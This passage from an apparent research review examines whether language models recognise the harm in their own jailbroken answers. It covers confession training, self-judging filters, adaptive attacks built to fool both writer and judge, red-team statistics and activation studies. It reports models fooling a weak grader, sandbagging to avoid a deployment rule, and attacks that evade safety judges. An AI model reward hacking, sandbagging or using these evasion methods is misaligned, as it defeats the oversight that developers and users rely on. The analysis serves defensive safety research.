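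A separate reward is meant to keep the confession honest. During training, one score covers the answer, including its correctness, helpfulness and safety. A different scoring model rates only how complete and accurate the confession is, and that rating never affects the answer's score. A model that cheated on a task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another by admitting it.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect training to favor honest confessions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so faking has the higher expected reward. Suppose it could also fool the confession grader half the time. If an honest admission convinces that grader more than half the time, admitting the fake has a higher expected reward than hiding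 it. Admissions should be convincing because a model can point to its own trick much more easily than it can solve the problem, and the grader only has to check what the model points to.

OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak grader. The task was to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, which led the grader to accept sentences of the wrong length. The same weak grader scored the confessions, yet the rate at which the model admitted its failures rose during training to nearly 100%.

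Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports that the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, whereas a judge's miss rate is a share of the harmful ones, so the two aren't directly comparable. If the model misbehaved in half the cases, it failed to confess to about 9% of its misbehaviour, and if it misbehaved in a tenth of them, it failed to confess to 44%. OpenAI says that nearly all the misses came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed, and that confessions worked even when the model answered without reasoning first.

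It is less clear how much of this comes from the training. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had behaved well, training changed little. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to say that it had failed an objective, while the untrained model more often said it was unsure. The trained model may have been more honest or just more thorough. On a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly, the confessions seemed to get worse after training. The model admitted giving wrong answers but often didn't say that it did so to avoid a rule against deploying high scorers.

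A model confesses in a later turn, which is one of the two positions where Khullar and colleagues found leniency. Wu asked them whether models are more lenient with themselves in that format, and after seeing the cross-model results he concluded "a straightforward 'Yes'". The confession tests used the model's own answers, so the results already include whatever bias remained after training. The results don't show whether the same model would have caught more in a fresh context.

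There is also an argument that a judge in the same conversation should do better. Barak and colleagues point out that the confessing model can draw on everything it computed while answering, including reasoning it didn't write down, which an outside judge lacks. They leave open whether models confess more accurately about their own transcripts than about those of other models. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that models without confession training judge their own work less accurately than other models' work, at least when they rate code.

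OpenAI tested confessions on behaviour such as cheating on tasks, scheming, breaking instructions and making things up, but doesn't report a test on jailbreaks. A jailbroken answer does what the user asked but breaks a developer's rule, so the confession would count it as a failure only if the model listed that rule among its obligations. Self-Guard's tags, which are also verdicts given in the same conversation, are better evidence on jailbreaks. The method's reported success suggests that training can make up for the disadvantage of judging in the same conversation, although the group did not compare the tags with fresh-context verdicts from the same model.

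## Can one attack fool the model as writer and as judge?

One attack can fool a model as both writer and judge, though an attack designed to do both often gets fewer harmful answers out of the writer. Most of the jailbreaks described so far were designed only to make the writer comply. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the safeguard and tries to defeat it too.

### Attackers who know about the filter

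A filter that stops every existing attack has been tested only on texts that weren't chosen to get past it. An attacker who can see which attempts the filter blocks can keep changing the attack until one gets through. If each new version has a 2% chance of passing, an attacker who tries 50 independent versions has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ chance of at least one success, or about 64%. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

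For this reason, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that a test must assume an attacker who knows the defence's design and has no artificial limit on computing power. The paper tested published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection under those conditions. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

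Defenders who run such tests themselves find gaps that are smaller but still large. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard held a fixed attack's success rate near zero but failed in roughly one case in three once the attacker adapted. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack on each defence with the best adaptive one. On a small Qwen3 model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. None of these results is specific to self-judgment.

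### Brown and colleagues attack their own filter

Brown and colleagues tested their self-check against an attack aimed at both the writer and the judge. The attack fooled even a judge that reads only the answer, which had seemed safer because the attacker can reach it only through the writer. The table compares this attack with the earlier one, which was aimed at the writer alone. In each row, the same model plays both roles.

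| Judge reads | Model | Writer-only attack, no check | Writer-only attack, with check | Attack on both, no check | Attack on both, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Llama 2 | 45% | 1% | 23% | 21% |
| Answer | Vicuna | 95% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Request and answer | Llama 2 | 45% | 2% | 48% | 6% |
| Request and answer | Vicuna | 95% | 3% | 80% | 21% |

When they judged answers without seeing the request, Vicuna stopped none of the 67 harmful answers and Llama 2 stopped 2 of 23. Judges that also saw the request stopped 42 of Llama 2's 48 harmful answers and 59 of Vicuna's 80. Including the request exposes the judge directly to the attack, but it also shows the judge what the user asked for, and in this test that context helped more than the exposure hurt.

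The figures of 6% and 21% are not the worst that Brown and colleagues found, however. They also tried several attacks that reached the judge directly through the request. This table gives the highest success rate with the check in place:

| Judge reads | Attacks tried | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 3 | 27% | 59% |
| Answer | 1 | 21% | 67% |
| Request and answer | 5 | 37% | 49% |

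No version is clearly the safest. The judge that read only answers faced one attack, and more attempts might have produced a higher figure.

### Does the filter still help?

Brown and colleagues conclude that a model with the self-check is safer than one without it, even when the attacker targets the judge. Every figure in the second table is below the 45% and 95% that the writer-only attack achieved with no check. But the drop did not always come from the judge catching harmful answers. When Vicuna judged only the answers, the fall from 95% to 67% happened entirely because the attack got fewer harmful answers out of the writer when it also had to fool the judge. The same happened in one test where Llama 2 read only the requests. The writer gave 27 harmful answers, and the judge let all 27 through.

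A defender might still count this as a benefit, since the judge forces the attacker to use a weaker attack. That benefit lasts only until someone finds an attack that fools the model in both roles without losing strength. One of Brown and colleagues' own attacks came close. Before the judge's check, it got harmful answers from Llama 2 on 63% of requests, compared with 45% for the writer-only attack. The judge helped by cutting the rate to 37%, but that was only 8 points below the writer-only attack's rate with no filter.

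GPT-4 was a stronger judge of Vicuna's answers. The most effective attack raised the success rate from 0% to 10%, and two others reached only 1%. GPT-4 may have had an easier test, though. The writer's success rate was the same whether Vicuna or GPT-4 was the judge, which suggests that Brown and colleagues made the attack for Vicuna and then tried it on GPT-4. An attack made for GPT-4 could succeed more often.

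Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are "not the strongest possible attacks against this defense" and say they meant them as a baseline. The figures are therefore lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Judges that explain themselves first

Wang and colleagues, who built SelfDefend, attacked several judges separately, with no writer to fool. Two automated methods made the judge from Phute and colleagues' filter miss harmful text in 99% and 82% of cases. The first Llama Guard missed 100% and 74%. The two small judges that Wang and colleagues trained missed 8% and 9% under one method and none under the other.

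The 99% figure probably overstates the danger to a real filter like Phute and colleagues', because its judge never reads the attacker's message. To fool that judge, the attack would have to carry over into the writer's answer, which Brown and colleagues showed is sometimes possible.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the order of a judge's steps. Their judges look for harm or summarise the request before giving a verdict, while Llama Guard gives its verdict first. The explanation is plausible, but the judges also differ in their training, and the test didn't separate the two causes.

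In a harder test, one message carried an attack on the writer, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, and another on the judge. These are the success rates:

| Attack method | Writer alone | With direct-prompt judge | Writer alone | With intent-prompt judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for strings | 43% | 32% | 47% | 4% |
| Trained attacking program | 100% | 15% | 83% | 2% |
| Automated rewriting of templates | 76% | 11% | 76% | 1% |

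The writer's rates differ between the two halves because each judge needed its own attack. On average, 19.3% of attacks beat the whole system with the direct-prompt judge and 2.3% with the intent-prompt judge. Both judges are fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, so they are closely related to the writer, but the different fine-tuning was apparently enough to stop most attacks from carrying over.

The intent-prompt judge may be weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues relied on the attack to push the judge into one particular form of wrong reply, but an attacker would accept any reply that let the request through. When they instead ran three automated attack methods against the whole system, the attacks succeeded 1% to 25% of the time, depending on the method and the model the judge guarded.

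### A grade instead of a yes or no

A more recent filter again uses one model in both roles. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, have the protected model grade each request before it answers. One prompt asks how malicious the request is and another asks how benign it is, each on a numerical scale. The software doesn't wait for a written reply. It reads the probability that the model gives to each number on the scale and takes the average weighted by those probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 9, the two averages combine as follows:

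score = ½ × maliciousness + ½ × (9 − benignness)

A request that averages 7 for maliciousness and 4 for benignness scores 6. The filter blocks anything above the midpoint, 4.5, so it would block this request. With both questions, the filter blocked 2% of harmless requests and let through 2.5% of jailbreaks. Without the benignness question, it blocked 29% of harmless requests, and without the maliciousness question, it let through 48% of jailbreaks.

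Zhang and colleagues then ran an automated attack designed to make each filter allow harmful requests. It got 47% of them past Llama Guard and 29% past SelfDefend with the direct prompt, but none past SelfGrader. This is the best result for a model guarding itself against an attack on the judge, and it comes from SelfGrader's designers. The attack aimed for the lowest grade, but any grade below the midpoint would have let the request through, so a less demanding attack might have succeeded.

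The attack success rate against the complete system, also 0%, is less informative because the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 that Zhang and colleagues protected answered only about 10% of ordinary jailbreaks without a filter. The filter was much weaker on a 13-billion-weight Vicuna, letting through 55% of human-written jailbreaks that weren't designed to fool the judge. A model that is easy to fool as a writer may also be a poor judge of requests, and self-judgment would then give the least protection to the models that need it most.

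### People paid to break the filter

Adaptive tests can also use human attackers instead of automated ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The judges in these filters are classifiers separate from the model that writes the answers. Anthropic paid people to look for a single jailbreak that would work on eight forbidden questions. It counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

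Anthropic's older system used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers without the requests. Testers got past it partly by having the model write answers that looked harmless out of context. They found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. When a classifier checked each answer together with its request, testers found 2 in 226,000 attempts.

That is roughly half the rate, but two events are too few to be sure of an improvement. At the old rate, testers would have found about 4 in 226,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce 2 or fewer about one time in five. Later versions also read the request and the answer together, and their results are stronger evidence of an improvement. Across all three newer systems, testers found 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. The newer systems differed in other ways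 too, including the models behind the classifiers and, in one round, the questions and the payment scheme.

Like Brown and colleagues' results, these support showing the judge the request. They also show that a low vulnerability rate per attempt doesn't guarantee safety, because the rate measures how hard a jailbreak is to find, and a determined attacker may need only one. For one of the newer systems, experts outside the paid programme found jailbreaks that got it to answer all the questions, although this took considerable effort and automated tools.

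### Do shared weights mean shared mistakes?

A harmful answer gets through only if the writer and the judge both fail, so it matters whether they fail on the same inputs. If the writer fails on a share w of attacks and the judge on a share j, the chance that both fail is:

P(both fail) = w × j + ρ × √(w(1 − w) × j(1 − j))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure. Suppose the writer fails on 30% of attacks (w) and the judge on 10% (j). Then 3% of attacks would get past both if the failures were independent, 5.9% if ρ were 0.21, and 10% if the judge failed only where the writer did.

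*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) finds an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. At that level, ten judges give about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two models' errors coincide more often when the models share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If related models share mistakes, two copies of one model might share the most.

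But these studies compare models doing the same task. Writing and judging are different tasks, and a model can fail at only one of them. Under the writer-only attack, Vicuna almost always failed as a writer but not as a judge. A model is more likely to fail in both roles when it doesn't recognise the harm at all. There is a hint of this in SelfDefend, where GPT-4 answered nearly all the rewritten requests that its own check had missed.

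Shared weights also help an attacker, who can find the weaknesses of both writer and judge by studying one model. Still, the one direct comparison, *PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024), found no sign that a model is worse than others at guarding itself. Guards cut one attack's success rate on a 33-billion-weight Vicuna from 90% to 14–16%. Attacks aimed at the guard raised the success rate to 55–59% when Vicuna guarded itself and to 61–73% when another model did. The comparison covers one writer and two guards, so it can't rule out that sharing weights makes a model a slightly worse guard.

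Anthropic's work suggests that even the protected model may provide a good second check if the filter reads its activations instead of asking it a question. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe, which converts a weighted sum of the model's activations into a probability of harm. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break the filters, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. However, the probe's score is not a verdict the model gave in words, and nobody in this comparison was adapting an attack to the probe.

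Shared mistakes can also distort the tests. *Position* (2025), a paper on the weaknesses of research into attacks on language models, warns that a filter can look nearly perfect without being effective if it resembles the model that scores the test. Suppose a writer gives 100 harmful answers and the filter misses 20 of them. If the scoring model fails to recognise 15 of those 20 as harmful, the measured attack success rate will be 5% instead of 20%.

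## Why does a model write an answer that it will call harmful?

The evidence best supports the view that recognising harm and refusing to help with it are partly separate abilities, and that a model writing an answer often doesn't make the judgment it would make if someone asked for one. Four explanations are worth testing, and more than one can be true:

- The jailbreak blocks refusal but not recognition. If so, a model should still flag a request with the jailbreak in full view, and its activations should register harm even while it complies.
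- Judging is easier than answering. A judge settles one question in one word, while a writer also has to follow instructions and be useful. If so, a model should make fewer mistakes as judge than as writer on the same requests, with or without a jailbreak.
- The judge does not see the jailbreak. If so, its verdicts should get worse once it does.
- Nobody asked the model. If so, an instruction to check for harm before answering should sharply cut the number of harmful answers, even when there is no jailbreak.

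Results from earlier sections already limit two of these explanations. Judging can't be easier in general, since all 13 models in SG-Bench judged worse than they answered when the requests were plain. Hiding the jailbreak from the judge made little difference in Brown and colleagues' test of attacks aimed at the writer. It may matter a lot for some models, though, since GPT-3.5 missed nearly all the human-written jailbreaks when it judged the requests in SelfDefend.

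### How refusal can fail on its own

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two ways in which safety training fails. The first is competing objectives: a model is trained to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a jailbreak can make the first two aims conflict with safety. The second is mismatched generalisation: pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand an unusual request that it never learned to refuse. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tested on GPT-4 and an early Claude model.

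Both ideas predict that a model can write an answer it would judge harmful, but for different reasons. If the cause is conflicting aims, the model faces much less conflict as a judge, because following the instruction to give a verdict is also the safe thing to do. If the cause is mismatched generalisation, the judge might also fail to flag the strange request, but it should be better at flagging an answer written in ordinary language.

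The success of these attacks doesn't prove the theory correct, since an attack can work for reasons its designer didn't intend. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the theory a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for such failures are still poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further evidence for mismatched generalisation.

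### Two responses to the same request

The most direct test gives a model the same jailbroken request twice, once to answer and once to judge. *SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models this way on 500 harmful requests, all disguised by one automated rewriting method. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 flagged every request as harmful but resisted only 21% of them when answering. Almost all the models showed a large gap between judging and answering.

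The judging-answering gap is the share of cases in which a model's verdict on a request and its behaviour towards that request disagree:

gap = (flagged but answered harmfully + not flagged but answered safely) / all requests

For the large Qwen2.5, the gap was 79%, all of it from requests that it flagged and then answered.

Ding and colleagues later ran a similar test on two smaller models, using 480 requests in four kinds of disguise. Each model judged the requests, and GPT-4o rated the answers. The four possible combinations of verdict and answer can be calculated from the published rates:

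| Verdict on the request | Answer | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | 51% | 13% |
| Harmful | Harmful | 21% | 62% |
| Harmless | Safe | 15% | 6% |
| Harmless | Harmful | 13% | 19% |
| Gap | | 36% | 68% |

Qwen2.5's verdicts were almost unrelated to its behaviour. It gave harmful answers to about 83% of the requests it flagged and about 76% of those it didn't. Llama 3.1's verdicts were somewhat related to its behaviour. It gave harmful answers to 29% of the requests it flagged and 46% of the rest.

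Qwen2.5 was much better at judging than at answering. It failed to flag 25% of the requests but gave harmful answers to 81%. The difference was small for Llama 3.1, which failed to flag 28% and gave harmful answers to 34%. How much better a model is at judging than at answering therefore depends heavily on the model, and one that rarely gives harmful answers to jailbreaks may be no better at judging.

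These gaps can't be explained by the judge not seeing the jailbreak, because it was given the same disguised request as the writer. However, the judge was given the request as material to assess, not as an instruction to carry out.

The verdicts may also overstate how well the judges recognise harm. Ding and colleagues asked very broadly whether the text contained "any potentially negative, dangerous, unethical, illegal, or harmful content", and every request in the test was harmful. A judge that flagged anything in an elaborate disguise, much as some of Brown and colleagues' judges flagged anything with an attack string, would have scored 100%. Without disguised harmless requests for comparison, we can't tell how much of the large Qwen2.5's perfect score came from recognising harm.

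### Rewarding a model for acting on its verdict

If a model's verdicts are better than its answers, developers could use the verdicts to train the answers. Ding and colleagues' method, also called SDGO, does this with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a request, which may or may not contain a jailbreak, and then judges both the request and each answer. These verdicts set the reward:

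| Model's verdict on the request | Model's verdict on its answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | 1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Safe | Harmful | −0.5 |

A model could get most of these rewards by refusing everything, so it also judges whether each answer is appropriate. If it judges a safe answer inappropriate, the answer's reward changes sign. Refusing a request that the model has judged safe gets a reward of −0.5 instead of 0.5, and dodging a harmful request without clearly refusing it gets −1 instead of 1.

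Training then compares the answers to one request with each other. An answer's advantage is

advantage = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a jailbroken request that it has judged harmful, and two are clear refusals. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each refusal has an advantage of about 1.7 and each harmful answer about −0.6. If all eight answers are harmful, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request. The method therefore needs the model to refuse at least occasionally, and Ding and colleagues sampled the eight answers at different levels of randomness, which makes some variety more likely.

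These are the results before and after training:

| | Llama 3.1 before | Llama 3.1 after | Qwen2.5 before | Qwen2.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, disguises used in training | 34% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
| Judging-answering gap on the same requests | 36% | 0% | 68% | 1% |
| Attack success, new requests or new attacks | 28% | 0% | 51% | 3% |
| Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests refused | 6% | 10% | 2% | 6% |
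| School maths problems solved | 88% | 90% | 94% | 91% |

The maths scores come from only 100 questions, so the small changes mean little. The increase in refusals is a real drawback. On 250 harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, refusals rose from about 15 to 25 for Llama 3.1 and from about 5 to 15 for Qwen2.5. Ding and colleagues point out that their method caused fewer refusals than most of the alternatives they tried. They also trained on harmless requests in the same disguises as the harmful ones, but don't report how often the trained models refuse such requests.

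The reward may contribute to this problem. If the model judges a harmless request harmful and refuses it, it gets 1, more than the 0.5 it would get for judging the request correctly and helping. The judge is also the model in training, so its judgments can shift as its weights change, and nobody outside the process corrects them.

The model's own verdicts can't fully explain why attack success fell to zero either. Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned the original models on answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cut attack success to 4% for Llama 3.1 and 6% for Qwen2.5. Any reasonable safety training on these disguises seems to work well.

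Ding and colleagues looked for more specific evidence by fine-tuning both the original Qwen2.5 and the SDGO-trained version on verdicts alone, using 2,520 harmful requests labelled harmful. If judging and answering are linked, practice at judging should improve the answers. Average attack success fell from 3% to 0% in the SDGO-trained model and from 51% to 46% in the original. They conclude that SDGO had linked the two abilities. But the SDGO-trained model gave 8 fewer harmful answers out of 300, while the original gave 11 fewer. The SDGO-trained model had almost no room left to improve, so this test provides little evidence about the link.

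### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, recorded the activations of three chat models at the end of the user's request and again after the fixed markers that close the user's turn. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for harmful requests that it refused. After the markers, they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. So the earlier activations seem to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the later ones the decision to refuse.

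The researchers then altered the activations to test whether these patterns affect behaviour. They added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening the harm signal made the models answer yes, while strengthening the refusal signal left their answer at no. Strengthening a signal that merely accompanied the verdict wouldn't change it, so this is the strongest evidence that the harm signal influences a model's answers about harm. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without fully reversing the harm signal, as the first explanation predicts.

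That explanation doesn't fit every jailbreak. *HARC* (2026) compares three attacks. A role-play attack lowered the refusal signal and left the harm signal unchanged. An attack in which another language model rewrites the request lowered the harm signal but raised the refusal signal. An attack that presents the request as code lowered both, making the model's activations similar to those for a harmless request. In that case, the model seems not to have recognised the harm when it read the request.

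The harm signal returned once the model began to write. During the answer, the role-play and rewriting attacks produced activations similar to those for other harmful text, with strong harm and refusal signals. According to *HARC*, the model was already committed to complying by then. This would explain why a judge that reads the finished answer does well even when a judge that reads the request misses the harm. The code attack produced only a moderate signal during the answer, which fits the poor results that *Why Not Act on What You Know?* reports for self-checks on code-style attacks.

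Some of the most striking figures suggesting that jailbroken models still recognize harm are less informative than they look. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), an attack on a small Qwen2.5 model cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A probe of the model's activations gave the harmful requests it answered under attack an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 for harmful requests without the attack and 0.055 for harmless ones. But the attack acts only on the start of the reply, and the probe reads activations for the request, which the model has already processed by then, so the attack couldn't have changed the score. The experiment does show that a strong harm signal isn't enough to make a model refuse.

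*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tests whether a signal of this kind tracks harm or only predicts refusal. It uses diffusion language models, which start from a blank answer and fill it in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. A classifier read the activations at the blank answer positions before the model had filled in any words. The median score was 0.998 for harmful requests that the model then answered and 0.008 for harmless requests that it then refused. A signal that only predicted refusal would have given the opposite result. But a tenth of the refused harmless requests scored above 0.917, so refusal seems to contribute to the signal in some cases.

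All these readings depend on a classifier or comparison that the researchers built. They show that a model's activations contain information about harm, but not that the model would give a correct verdict if asked.

### Models trained to comply

Someone with access to a model's weights can remove its refusals without a jailbreak, for example by training it to comply. This makes for a cleaner test, because the request stays plain and contains no attack that the judge could miss or be misled by. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compared three ways of removing refusals from the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 and the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded complying with harmful requests, fine-tuning on examples of harmful answers, and editing the weights to suppress the refusal signal.

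All three raised the models' harmfulness scores to nearly 5 on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers then asked each model whether the same harmful requests broke safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse them, and how much practical help an answer would give. They took the verdicts from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible replies, so badly formatted replies couldn't affect the results.

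The models trained by reinforcement learning judged the requests about as harmful as the original models did, while those fine-tuned on harmful examples largely stopped judging them harmful. Suppressing the refusal signal left Llama 3.1's verdicts almost unchanged but weakened Qwen2.5's. So a model that stops refusing may or may not still judge the requests harmful, depending on how it was made to comply.

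The partial loss in Qwen2.5 may come from how the researchers located the refusal signal. They took the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests, which could include the model's recognition of harm as well as its tendency to refuse. Removing that difference might then damage both.

Kabir and Tiganj tested only harmful requests, so a model that gave every request a high score would have passed. This is a bigger problem for the claim that any one model judges well than for the comparison between models.

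Kabir and Tiganj also asked the models about things that don't exist, to see whether they would invent an answer. After reinforcement learning, the share of these questions that Qwen2.5 went along with rose from 61% to 99%, and Llama 3.1's share rose from 16% to 97%. The reward seems to have taught the models to go along with almost anything, which is close to Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives. A model could learn that without changing its judgment of which requests are harmful. Further training reduced these shares to 79% for Qwen2.5 and 2% for Llama 3.1, but the models still complied with most harmful requests.

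### Does a moment's reflection help?

If a model still recognises harm, a prompt that makes it consider the harm might restore its refusals. Kabir and Tiganj added an instruction to think about whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it, then scored the answers again:

| Model | Made to comply by | Harmfulness, direct request | Harmfulness, with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
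| Qwen2.5 | Reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | Reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 4.9 | 2.5 |

With reflection, the Qwen2.5 model that still judged the requests harmful stopped complying, while the one that had stopped judging them harmful hardly changed. We would expect this if reflection works by drawing on the model's verdict. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that models fine-tuned on harmful examples don't respond to reflection, but their Llama 3.1 results contradict this. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 improved by 2.4 points, slightly more than the 2.3 points of the version trained by reinforcement learning, even though it had largely stopped judging the requests harmful.

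Damage to the model's general abilities might explain this. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1's score fell from 77% to 2% on school maths problems and from 68% to zero on programming tasks. A model in that state may give confused replies to longer prompts, and those replies aren't very harmful. The same damage could also explain its loss of verdicts, since a model that can't follow a question won't judge well either. Qwen2.5 kept most of its maths ability, but its score for following instructions fell from 69% to 25%, which might be why it ignored the instruction to reflect.

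The two kinds of training didn't use matched settings, and Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that this may partly explain the greater damage from fine-tuning. They also trained each version only once. Their results partly conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the internal harm signal. Both could be right if the signal remains in the activations but no longer affects the model's stated verdict. The two teams also used different models and different training, and nobody has measured the signal and the verdict in the same fine-tuned model.

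### Plain requests that models shouldn't help with

A model can also describe a harm and then help with it when nobody has attacked the model. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, wrote 20 scenarios in each of seven subjects and gave five open models two versions of each. One version asked the model to identify the harm, analyse the violations and recommend protections, while the other asked for help committing the harm. Another model scored the replies.

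The table shows how often the models gave substantial help, and the share of cases in which a model identified the harm clearly in one version and helped with it in the other:

| Subject | Gave substantial help | Identified the harm and also helped |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 15% | 4% |
| Corruption | 22% | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 25% | 14% |
| Election interference | 25% | 14% |
| Labour abuses | 50% | 39% |
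| Scientific fraud | 70% | 53% |
| Surveillance | 86% | 79% |

No jailbreak was used, so jailbreaking can't explain these mismatches. The variation between subjects suggests that the models learned to refuse a narrower range of harms than they can describe. Bugaud noticed that models refused more often on subjects covered by specific criminal laws and enforcement agencies, but the seven subjects were chosen to differ in this respect, and there are other possible explanations, such as that some of these harms may appear more often in safety training.

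The differences within a subject were just as large. Among the labour scenarios, the models never helped with exploiting migrants but helped with monitoring workers 84% of the time.

The second column overstates how well the models recognised harm on their own, because the question asking them to identify the harm tells them there is one. Almost any capable model can then describe it. If the models nearly always did so, the column mostly repeats how often they helped, which is consistent with the two columns rising together. A neutral question, such as whether the request is harmful, would have tested their judgment more fairly.

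Some of the help may also have been reasonable. A company can monitor its offices lawfully, and a consultant might warn a client about privacy and still design the system. A model may likewise decide that a harm it identifies calls for a warning rather than a refusal. The high figure for surveillance may therefore include both cases where the model ignored its own judgment and cases where it judged the harm too slight to refuse.

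Newer commercial models helped far less. Bugaud ran the scenarios on five of them through GitHub Copilot, a coding product that adds its own instructions and filters. The average rate of substantial help was 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, 9% for GPT-5.2 and 12.6% for GPT-4.1. Bugaud reports that the same gap between knowledge and action "reappears strongly" in these models, citing the fact that they were more willing to discuss a harm than to assist with it. But a model that explains why something is harmful and then refuses to help is acting on its judgment, so these figures show that knowledge and action agree. No person checked any of the scores, and the main scoring model, Gemma 3, was also one of the five open models tested.

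### What changes when someone asks first

A task that looks innocent is the easiest way to test the explanation that nobody asked the model whether the content was harmful. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, gave models harmful texts and asked them to do ordinary tasks with the texts, such as translating or summarising. Across nine tasks and 1,357 texts, GPT-5.2 produced a harmful response about 36% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro about 39%. Translation had the highest rate, averaging 51% over nine models.

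In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked six older models to translate 94 hateful texts under three kinds of instruction. One only set the task, another told the model to skip any safety check, and the third told it to check the text before starting. When told to check first, five of the models produced harmful translations less than 5% of the time. The rate for the sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, fell from 100% to 28%.

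Telling models to skip the check made little difference for most of them, which suggests that they weren't checking in the first place. The exception was GPT-4 Turbo, whose harmful response rate rose by 23 percentage points, so it had probably been checking some of the texts without being told to.

Chu and colleagues also compared each model's verdict on a text with whether it then translated the text. In more than 93% of cases, the model either refused to translate text it had called harmful or translated text it had called harmless. They describe models that translate harmful text without checking it as "unwitting accomplices".

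This close match is very different from the result for the large Qwen2.5, which flagged every request but resisted only a fifth of them. The position of the verdict probably explains much of the difference. Chu and colleagues' models wrote the verdict and then continued in the same reply, so the verdict was part of the text from which they predicted the next words. A translation would be unlikely to follow a statement that the text is unacceptable. Ding and colleagues asked for the verdict in a separate conversation, so it could not affect the answer. The 93% match is therefore better evidence of how models continue their own text than of whether they would act on a judgment they hadn't written down.

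All 94 texts were harmful, so a check that made the models refuse every translation would have produced the same fall. Chu and colleagues say that excessive refusal doesn't arise in their work because their texts are severe violations, but texts like these couldn't reveal it. A check like this one would also stop people who have good reasons to translate hateful material, such as content moderators and historians.

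Asking for a check also tells the model that the developer cares about safety, which may have its own effect. Ding and colleagues tested a reminder to answer responsibly and avoid harmful content, without asking for a verdict. It cut attack success from 34% to 11% on Llama 3.1 and from 81% to 41% on Qwen2.5. Reflection and safety checks include a similar hint, but neither Kabir and Tiganj nor Chu and colleagues compared their instruction with such a reminder. Part of the improvement they attribute to the model's judgment may therefore come from the mention of safety alone.

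## Does the verdict show that the model understood the harm, or cared about it?

When a model calls its own jailbroken answer harmful, people may take the verdict as evidence for any of three claims:

- The model can label the text harmful.
- The model represented the harm while it was writing.
- The model's grasp of harm governs what it does.

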